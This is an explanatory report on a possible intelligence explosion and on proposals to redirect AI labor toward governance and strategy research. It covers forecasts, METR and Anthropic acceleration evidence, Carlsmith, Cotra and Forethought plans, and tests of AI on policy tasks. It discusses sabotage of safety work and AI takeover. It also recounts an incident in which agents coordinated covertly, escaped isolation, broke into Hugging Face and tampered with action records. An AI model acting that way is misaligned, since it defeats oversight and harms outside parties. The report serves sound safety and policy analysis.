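# Using AI labor for governance and strategy research during a rapid intelligence explosion

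## What an intelligence explosion would demand of governance

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement, compressing years of progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1966, and it remained speculative for decades. AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building new ones, so how well laws, treaties and public institutions would function during such a period has become a practical question. One proposal is to use the same AI systems to research policy options, draft rules, analyze treaties and advise decision-makers. How much that could help depends on what governments would have to decide during an explosion, and how fast.

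AI labor is cognitive work that AI systems do in place of people. It is usually measured by the number of human researchers needed to produce the same output. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number for the AI company OpenAI, which has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stand in for one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and a tenfold allowance for error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. These figures describe a potential workforce, because the calculation assumes that a model with an expert's ability would cost no more to run than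 today's models do.

Governance research covers which laws, institutions, standards and agreements should steer AI and the technologies it brings, and how to put them in place. A typical question is how capable a company's AI systems must be before the law requires the company to report how much of its research it has automated. Strategy research covers which problems matter most, in what order they will arrive and what overall course to take. A typical question is whether a government with one year's warning should spend it on defenses against engineered viruses or on safeguards against a seizure of power.

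### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can substitute for human researchers, a century of technological development would probably take less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold and a given amount of it does about ten times as much work of the same quality as it did the year before. This difference in growth rates hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers do, total effort begins to grow at close to AI's rate.

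Doubling research effort yields less than double the progress, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard economic growth model and find that a century's progress in a decade requires research effort to rise at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement, effort still rises about ten-million-fold. A century's progress in a decade therefore requires AI to match human researchers and then keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, but it does not strictly require an intelligence explosion, to which they give roughly even odds.

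The doubtful step in the argument is from faster thinking to faster technological progress. Drug trials take time however many researchers there are, and a laboratory with a million brilliant theorists but one microscope would be limited by the microscope. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could drive it even if particle physics made no progress. They add that abundant AI labor would design far better experiments and get more out of old data. After allowing for the delays, they call the compressed century "more likely than not", a much more cautious conclusion than the raw growth figures alone would suggest.

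The unevenness they concede in their first reply matters for governance, because uneven progress may be harder to manage than fast progress. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture vaccines and deliver them to each recipient.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In this scenario, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form in less than eight months. It is implausible that these organizations would form so quickly, since human institutions would not speed up along with physics research.

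Most lists of what governments would have to settle in such a decade start with new weapons, including engineered pathogens, drone swarms, and devices nobody has thought of yet. Governments would have to decide who may build them and how to check compliance. Whoever controls the most capable AI might use it to take over a state, so someone has to decide how to divide that control and keep it accountable. If some AI systems merit moral consideration, governments would need to decide what legal rights they have. And if mining or settling space becomes cheap, the first to arrive could claim enormously valuable resources unless a legal framework for such claims already exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these decisions to come in rapid succession and many of them to be hard to reverse. They think well-aligned AI could help with some, but that an agreement to share power, for example, is feasible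 only if people work on it before the explosion.

### How automated research could accelerate itself

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is about the intelligence explosion itself. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic; and the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

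Full automation of research would not guarantee acceleration. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the research labor that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues model progress as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\beta$ stands for how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and $\lambda$ for how much additional labor contributes. Under full automation the researchers are themselves software, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Everything then hangs on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$. If $r$ is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If it is below 1, progress fades.

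Chan and colleagues take their values from an earlier study by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI and found central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's speed then takes five weeks.

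That result depends on the estimate of $r$, which is poor. For two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly alongside software, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from more hardware, which would make the true $r$ lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make $r$ higher.

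Other frictions could slow progress even if $r$ is favorable. Experiments need computing power, and the evidence is mixed on whether it would become a bottleneck. Training data may run short in fields where a model cannot quickly test its own attempts. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of its designers' skill. Chan and colleagues say direct evidence is lacking on both of these last points. They conclude that there is a coherent pathway to an explosion, that productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for one, and that newer systems are probably approaching it. Besides the speed of progress, they worry that people who take less part in AI research may lose the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong in it, and that a state or company that can out-think all its rivals may no longer answer to the institutions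 meant to check it.

### How far automation has come

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the faster trend to AI research projects of several months by mid-2028, though they call this tentative. The starting point for the extrapolation is uncertain, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

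Anthropic publishes a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work under only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the steepness of the rise is more informative than the exact level. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 30, 2026. The primer reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention.

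Neither measure shows whether AI is improving faster. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for that, set at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less firm, with a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

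METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The main result of its November report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's best guess attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling, then AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.8, which is so close to the threshold that a small change in either estimate could change whether it has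 been met.

The August finding of no doubling is no longer Anthropic's position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) sets this beside a document Anthropic issued a day earlier for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. That document said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", which is compatible with the statement to shareholders. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no AI system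 can yet develop the model that will replace it, but that one may soon be able to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this warning with open disbelief.

These numbers are limited evidence because they come from one company and concern well-specified tasks, which governance problems seldom are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for outsiders to check.

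The staff surveys are the least reliable evidence. Employees who use Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In a review of an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) had already judged such a survey to be weak evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and partly because people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. A twelvefold gain per person alongside a twofold gain in the pace of progress means that either the self-reports are inflated or most of the individual gain does not lead to faster model improvement.

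### A disputed premise

Researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them at AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and two participants dismissed the premise outright. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, above all in choosing which ideas to pursue, as opposed to carrying them out.

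The two camps explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, while skeptics said the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. The interviews cannot show which camp is right. The sample leans toward people already interested in the subject, since only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part and some of those recommended others. Field and colleagues published in 2026 but held the interviews in August and September 2025, and METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025. The skeptics were therefore arguing before the best evidence against them existed, though that acceleration, a doubling of pace, is still far from an explosion.

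Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of an AI generating ever better AIs by itself is nonsense, as elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* reports. He argues that a system cannot keep improving unless it can also improve its training, expand its hardware and pass demanding real-world tests. His argument is a stronger form of the compute objection, and nobody has yet produced the data to refute it.

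Governments therefore have to prepare for something that may not come, and much of the evidence is held privately by the companies involved. For that reason, Chan and colleagues put visibility first. They want policymakers to consider standardized reporting, checked by outside auditors, on how far companies have automated their research and how fast their models are improving. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also favored this sort of transparency, but they were split over fixed "red lines" that would trigger a forceful response. Next, Chan and colleagues want ways to pace an explosion, such as tools for verifying international agreements and conditions that a company must meet before it scales up automated research. Their remaining priority is adaptation, which includes writing emergency plans in advance and safely bringing AI systems into policymaking.

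## Proposals to redirect AI labor to governance

Chan and colleagues recommend bringing AI systems into policymaking, which could mean anything from giving civil servants a chatbot to using a large share of the world's AI computing power for work on treaties and regulation. Several researchers have made more specific proposals. They all want AI labor to go into protecting society from powerful AI as well as into building it, but they disagree about which problems it should work on and how much people have to do before it can help.

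### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's proposal, "AI for AI safety", covers any strategy that relies mainly on future AI labor to deal with the alignment problem, without requiring a radical advance by human researchers first. The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that do what people intend and do not try to take power from them.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which is how an intelligence explosion would work. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already control to get better at controlling more capable ones. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If alignment research still depended on human labor while capabilities research ran on AI labor, Carlsmith expects companies would soon have systems they could not control, unless they slowed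 down a great deal.

The safety loop works by strengthening three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer AI development, and to hold it back when safety requires.

Governance falls mostly under capability restraint. AI systems could act as negotiators, find ways to make promises credible, invent devices that monitor chip activity, and improve export controls and domestic regulation. They could also show a company's leaders the likely consequences of releasing a model, which might make the company more cautious without any law. Under risk evaluation, Carlsmith singles out forecasting because forecasts can eventually be scored against events, and those scores can be used to train and judge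 the AI.

He gives less weight to the general quality of institutions and public reasoning. Improving them would help, but he thinks their effect on the risk of losing control of AI is too diffuse for safety work to target them. Other proposals treat better collective decision-making as one of the main purposes of AI labor.

In a comment on the essay, a reader named John objects that the scheme describes a single developer, with one level of capability it has reached and one level it can handle safely. But each developer has its own levels, and everyone's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replies that he acknowledged this complication elsewhere and left it out for simplicity. The omission is harmless when explaining the loops, but it matters for governance, since one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on.

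### The sweet spot

Carlsmith suggests doing as much of this work as possible within a band of capability that he calls the "sweet spot". AI systems in this band are capable enough to improve the security factors radically, but they have no way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A strategy built on the sweet spot has five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it by strengthening the precautions.
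2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Get the AI systems to do safety work as well as they are able to, which researchers call elicitation.
4. Do a great deal of that work.
5. Hope that the situation is then much better.

Staying in the sweet spot requires companies to hold back more capable systems, which also leaves the safety loop with less capable help. Someone also has to pay for the large amount of safety work. Carlsmith presents the fifth step as a hope and takes no position on how much computing power would be enough.

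The idea also affects when to slow AI development down. Suppose governments and companies will tolerate only one slowdown. A slowdown within the sweet spot would give capable but still controllable AI systems time to do useful work. An earlier one would mostly give extra time to human researchers, and a later one would mean working with systems that could already take over. Carlsmith is not sure that tolerance for slowdowns is limited in this way. An early slowdown might build coalitions and habits of cooperation that make the next one easier, and he thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment.

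He does not claim that a usable sweet spot exists, and he names three core objections to the whole approach. The first is evaluation failures, where people cannot tell good safety work from bad and so cannot train AI systems to do it well. The second is differential sabotage, where AI systems that want power deliberately do safety work badly but other work properly. The third, which he calls "dangerous rogue options," is that any system capable enough to help would also be capable enough to take over, so people would need to have solved much of the alignment problem before using it. He also raises some practical worries, including that the skills for accelerating AI may arrive long before the skills for making it safe.

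Chan and colleagues recount an incident from July 2026 that bears on these objections. OpenAI had set about 1,200 of its AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorization, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They were far from able to disempower humanity, so a sweet spot may still exist. But its existence depends on precautions, and those of a leading company failed in this case.

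### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before joining METR, uses the term "crunch time" for the period when AI can greatly speed up research but is not yet beyond human control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, she said that almost 100% of AI labor during crunch time would by default go into making AI systems better and more numerous, and that a complete pause would reduce that share to 0%. She wants governments and companies to consider the whole range in between, and to move as much AI labor as they can into protecting society from the next generations of AI.

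She lists alignment first because everything else depends on it. She then lists defenses that have little to do with AI's own motives. AI systems could find and patch security holes in power grids and weapons systems before attackers use similar AI to find them. They could also help to detect new pathogens, develop medical countermeasures and, with robots, manufacture protective equipment. Her more speculative suggestions are about governance. AI might help people work out together what is true, search the enormous range of possible policies for ones that many people like, and negotiate settlements between rivals. She would put most of the problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse list, including how to divide resources in space, under this heading of coordination, compromise, negotiation and truth-seeking.

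Cotra admits that many people who worry about AI dismiss her plan because using a dangerous technology to contain its own dangers sounds reckless. She answers that societies have done this before. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police also use cars. She concedes that the comparison is weakened by the fact that nobody had to adapt to cars within a year. She thinks AI could go from automating AI research to vastly superhuman ability in about 12 months by default, and she would like the transition to take at least ten times as long. She sees her proposal as compatible with a slowdown, since it partly answers what people should do with the extra time.

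The plan needs a window of at least six months or so that people can see coming, and AI systems need to develop the right skills in time. In an unlucky case, they would become extremely good at AI research and nothing else, and crunch time would pass before anyone could use them for protective work. Cotra thinks policy design and negotiation are especially at risk of falling behind. When she gave the interview, AI was already speeding up her friends' machine-learning research, but it was much worse at helping her decide which projects to fund. Companies can train a model to write code by checking whether the code runs, but most of her own work has no such check.

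Carlsmith suggests the opposite, that AI might help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. Nobody has settled which is right, and the answer determines whether governance could use AI labor before the most dangerous period or only during it. To improve lagging skills, Cotra proposes using AI systems that are good at AI research to make AI better at the neglected subjects. That might succeed, but it would use some of the short time available.

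Her assessment of what AI could do is also out of date. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, says they recorded the interview on October 20, 2025. At the time she expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) mentions her March 2026 article "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", which discusses forecasts she had made in January.

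Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies did not carry it out. The leading companies all expect AI to do much of their future safety work, but according to Wiblin none has committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labor. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because competitors would overtake it if it assigned more. Governance research would probably get less AI labor than technical safety research, since companies need some safety work to make their products usable but have no comparable need for treaty analysis.

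### Three groups of tools

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes choosing the AI applications that matter most for surviving the transition and speeding up their development now, before crunch time. The paper sorts these applications by function. Epistemic tools help people see which challenges are coming and what might work against them, coordination tools help them agree on a strategy, and risk-targeted tools help them carry it out.

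Epistemic tools include systems for forecasting, fact-checking and working through philosophical questions. In a podcast with Moorhouse, Vaintrob discusses how they might have helped early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A government could have asked trusted AI advisers what the country should do and received a well-supported report that drew attention to ventilation, which many schools neglected. She thinks the advice could have been useful even if each party had its own partisan AI, because no party benefits when its voters die.

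Coordination tools are meant to make agreements easier to reach. Negotiators can usually revise a proposal only a few times, and they often limit the number of parties to keep the talks manageable. Vaintrob imagines each party briefing an AI delegate on its preferences and on what it is willing to disclose. The delegates could work through a huge number of drafts and bring back a promising one for people to accept or reject. Other coordination tools would verify that parties keep their promises without exposing their secrets.

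Risk-targeted tools include automated alignment research, better information security and systems that monitor for dangerous pathogens. Vaintrob jokingly calls this group the "cop-out cluster" because it amounts to automating whatever work someone already considers important.

Several of these tools could do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small clique gain and keep power. Technology for making binding commitments could help extortionists make credible threats, or bind humanity to choices it made before it understood them. A government that wanted to use these tools would therefore also need to regulate how others use them.

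The case for acting early depends on the order in which capabilities arrive. Markets will eventually produce most useful applications, so a deliberate push might speed up a profitable product by only weeks, but it could speed up one that few customers would pay for by many months or even years. When AI is improving fast, a few weeks can determine whether a defense arrives before the threat it is meant to stop. Another advantage is that one group can speed up a helpful tool alone, while delaying a harmful one often takes broad agreement.

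The paper suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) should focus on this, but it gives no calculation for the figure. Faster development would also achieve little if nobody used the results, a concern Vaintrob raises several times. For example, people could easily ignore an AI system that graded political pundits on their past predictions.

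### Which problems can wait

Deferral means leaving a problem for later, more capable AI systems to solve. There is a simple argument for working only on alignment now and deferring everything else. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it would take over and no other preparation would matter, and if it is aligned, people could ask it to solve their remaining problems.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today will make a difference only until that AI arrives. Technology for reshaping human preferences will probably come late enough that most preparation for it can wait, although a few people should still learn the subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a test for identifying problems that people cannot safely defer.

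Some problems will arise before AI can help solve them. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and a superintelligent system built later could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control that too. AI may also damage public debate before it becomes capable enough to help repair the damage. In some cases, people can postpone the problem. For example, an agreement to delay settlement missions beyond the solar system would leave more time to work out, with AI's help, who should be allowed to go.

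The chance to deal with other problems ends before they arise. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which will affect how many drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A deal to share power is easiest to reach while no side knows who will win the race to superintelligence.

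Delays can also cause opportunities to be missed. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advice might not shorten this much. Officials need time to learn the background to a decision. They also serve terms of several years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in office when it ends.

The last part of the test is whether early work can change what help AI gives and who gets it. Procurement and privacy rules may prevent officials from using the best AI when they need it most, but governments can revise those rules in advance. Companies can decide now whether their models should flatter politicians or challenge them. Wider access also matters because if only a small group had superintelligent advice, everyone else would find it hard to hold that group to account.

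An example with illustrative numbers shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a government needs an inspection scheme for a treaty conference in month 15. Human researchers would take 24 months to design it. AI that could design it in one month will arrive in month 18, unless someone speeds up its development.

| Plan | AI arrives | Scheme is ready | Ready for the conference? |
|---|---|---|---|
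| Start now with human researchers | not used | month 24 | No |
| Wait for AI | month 18 | month 19 | No |
| Bring the AI forward by five months | month 13 | month 14 | Yes |

Let $h$ be the time people would need, $a$ the month in which the AI arrives, $d$ the time the AI needs, and $w$ the month in which the window closes. Waiting for the AI is faster than starting now if $a + d < h$. In this example, $a + d = 19$ and $h = 24$, so the usual argument for deferral holds. But waiting succeeds only if $a + d \le w$, and $w = 15$, so the AI would finish too late.

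The government has to get the AI at least four months sooner or postpone the conference by at least four months. The AI will not exist until month 18, three months after the conference ends, so even a system that designed the scheme instantly would be too late. Having people start now and hand over to the AI in month 18 would also be too late, even though they would have done three quarters of the work by then and the AI could finish the rest in about a week.

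Delays after the research is done make the deadline tighter. If officials needed three months to approve the finished scheme, even the accelerated plan would end in month 17, and the AI would have to arrive by month 11 instead of month 13. A procurement rule that kept officials from using the AI for two months would also make the accelerated plan fail, because the scheme would not be ready until month 16.

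The example supplies all the dates, but in practice nobody knows when AI will be able to design a good inspection scheme, and people may not recognize a deadline until it has passed. This uncertainty is a reason to do some early work on any problem with a plausible deadline, even if AI later makes much of that work redundant.

### The case for human labor first

Some people reject the premise these proposals share because they believe AI labor will remain either unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who say that plans to align AI with AI's help contain an "ordering error" because developers need aligned systems before they can safely rely on them, and the plans include no account of where the first aligned system comes from.

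Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Carlsmith reports that in early 2024 they thought humans were not intelligent enough to attempt alignment. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This would probably take a long time, so it would also require a long worldwide pause in AI development.

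Carlsmith agrees that the objections behind this view are serious and that a pause would be valuable, but he argues that people should not give up on AI labor before they have tried hard to make it work. If an explosion begins, AI will do more and more of the world's research, and a safety effort without it would fall behind. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research and doubtful that governments could sustain a long global pause. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely only on restraint or human labor.

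This argument is about which risk to take, and it does not refute MIRI's position. If AI systems capable of useful alignment research could also take over, they would be no safer to use just because a pause is hard to arrange. The choice between the two sides depends mostly on whether AI systems can be capable enough to do useful alignment research but not capable enough to take over, and neither side can demonstrate that yet.

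There is less disagreement about using AI labor for governance than for alignment. MIRI's plan needs an international pause, and AI systems too weak to threaten anyone might help with some of the work of designing, negotiating and verifying it. The Cognitive Revolution argues that even people who campaign to pause AI should be using it intensively. Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours gives a reason for caution, though, because a misaligned system that wanted to keep its options open would have a motive to do bad work on biodefense or public reasoning as well as on alignment. Moving AI labor from alignment to governance would therefore not by itself make that labor trustworthy.

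## Researching and drafting policy with AI

The proposals for moving AI labor into governance assume that AI systems can do the ordinary work of policy research. One question for such research is how capable a company's AI must be before the company has to report how far it has automated its research. Answering it involves clarifying the question, gathering evidence, comparing possible rules, and drafting, checking and revising a text. Researchers have tested AI on these steps separately, mostly on subjects such as postal voting and climate policy, and the results vary a lot between steps.

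### Framing the question

At this step, an AI system reads a broad request and some background documents, then writes a problem statement that explains what is going wrong, whom it affects and what will happen if nobody acts.

*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on turning a scientific paper into a policy brief, which is a short summary for policymakers. Most of its 18 tasks use 85 papers, largely on energy, climate and health, paired with briefs that their authors had published. In one task, a model read the whole paper and wrote the section of the brief that explains the policy problem. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the result with the authors' version and scored it out of 100. Six of the 13 models scored above 90. Two people paid to do the same task scored about 94 and 96, though on only three papers.

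This is weak evidence about framing, because each paper started from a problem that had already been defined. Most of the work on the reporting law is deciding what the problem is, and each possible problem leads to a different law. Companies might be hiding their progress or measuring it in incompatible ways, or officials might be unable to interpret the numbers even if they had them.

In *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (Grossmann 2026), Stanford political economist Andrew Hall said that AI is not very good at coming up with ideas for papers but very good at carrying out an idea he brings to it. He and Grossmann also discussed the economist Joshua Gans, who spent a year on AI-led research. Gans published some of the papers but was disappointed, partly because it was hard to judge which ideas were good. Open-ended judgments like this lack the automatic checks that, as Cotra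 noted, help companies train models to write code.

### Gathering evidence

Next, the system receives a list of things to find out and returns data, summaries and analysis. Hall ran an unusually well-documented test of this step in January 2026. He asked Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can browse the web and run programs on a user's computer, to update a paper that he and three colleagues published in 2020. The paper examined whether mailing a ballot to every registered voter helps one party. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had adopted this policy at different times, so the researchers could compare early adopters with late ones. They found that the policy raised turnout by about two percentage points and made little difference to the Democrats' share of the vote.

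Hall gave Claude the old paper with its data and code, and Claude wrote a long set of instructions for Claude Code. Claude Code first reproduced the old results. It then collected data on the elections from 2020 to 2024, reran the analysis and wrote a new paper, stopping after each stage for Hall to tell it to continue. This took less than an hour. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then did the same update by hand. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) compares the two versions.

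Claude Code reproduced the original estimates exactly. It found the right adoption date for 29 of 30 California counties, and Straus had at first made the same mistake about the thirtieth because the official website was unclear. Where both had results for the same election, their figures matched almost perfectly. But Claude Code left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, although its instructions covered them. It collected 2,376 observations of vote share, compared with Straus's 2,609. The gap hardly affected the estimates because every county in those two states already voted by mail.

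A change in the law caused a more important problem. The original paper counted a California county as having the policy once it joined a state scheme called the Voter's Choice Act. After the paper came out, California guaranteed every voter a mail ballot for the 2020 election and later made this permanent, so all its counties had the policy whether or not they had joined the scheme. Claude Code kept the old definition and did not mention the new law. Hall thinks that most human research assistants would have done the same, but that an exceptional one would have warned him. Straus calculated the results using both the old definition and one that accounted for the new law.

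| Estimated effect of voting by mail, in percentage points | Original paper (to 2018) | Claude Code (to 2024) | Straus, old definition | Straus, allowing for the new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

For vote share, the choice of definition changed the estimate much more than Claude Code's data errors did. Neither definition is clearly better, since counting all of California from 2020 leaves no late adopters to compare after that date, but a policymaker would want to know about the choice. In research on the reporting law, classifying companies by a threshold that the legislature had since changed would be a similar mistake, and it could make the conclusion wrong even if every number were accurate.

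Straus confirmed that every work Claude Code cited was real, though language models are known for inventing citations. The literature review was thin. It covered the eight papers listed in the instructions and only one other study of the policy's effects since 2020.

Claude Code did much worse when it had to go beyond the original paper. It was told to compare the policy's effects before and after 2018, but it grouped counties by adoption date instead and left out the adjustments for county trends that had changed the main results. It also never calculated turnout for 2022, though it had the data. When Straus ran the missing comparison with the fullest adjustment for trends, he found a difference worth investigating, as the effect on the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points lower after 2018 than before.

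An AI system can miss local context because it cannot read the sources that contain it. *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) reports an example from Hall, whose lab asked AI models for voting advice in Japan. All of them recommended the Japanese Communist Party to users with left-of-center views. The major Japanese news outlets block AI models, while the party runs a large newspaper with open archives. An AI system researching the reporting law could likewise rely too much on companies' own publications, which are free to read, and miss what regulators know but have not put online.

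AI's advantage at this step is that it can repeat a well-defined procedure many times. Xu and Yang (2026) used an automated workflow to run a standard set of checks on 215 statistical analyses from 92 studies, all of which used instrumental variables, a method for estimating cause and effect. A legislature could use checks like these to find out which published results are fragile before relying on them.

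### Comparing the options

Suppose the research produces three draft laws. One requires companies to report to a regulator, another requires them to publish audited figures, and the third only encourages disclosure. An AI system then compares the three drafts against a set of criteria.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool for comparing AI policies. It scores how strongly a document emphasizes five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a weighted list of items, with 31 items across the five goals. Under safety and security, for example, testing requirements count for 25% and whistleblower protections for 10%.

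The tool cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, then converts each passage and each item's definition. If $p$ is the list for a passage in document $D$ and $r_i$ is the list for item $i$, the item's score is

$$s_i = \max_{p \in D} \frac{p \cdot r_i}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert r_i \rVert}$$

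The fraction measures how similar two lists are, so each item's score comes from the passage that matches it best. The weights are used to combine these item scores into a score from 0 to 100 for each goal.

To check the tool, Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts, who commented on the items but found the weights too abstract to criticize. They also scored 91 policies they had selected as models of the five goals, and 73 scored highest on the goal they were meant to represent. Because the team had also used these policies to develop the tool, it ran another test on 883 US government documents from a Georgetown University database. The tool, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 each assigned broadly the same share of documents to three of the goals, but they differed over whether to put documents under safety or national security. Similar shares are a sign of consistency, but all three systems could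 still be wrong about the same documents.

The similarity scores are hard to use for ranking because most fall between 40 and 65. Carvão and colleagues argue that the scores cluster partly because AI policies pursue several goals at once, though they accept that embedding models also tend to compress scores into a narrow range. This compression looks serious in at least one case. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a landmark competition law, scores 50.31 for antitrust, only about one point above the AI provisions of a US defense bill, which score 49.29.

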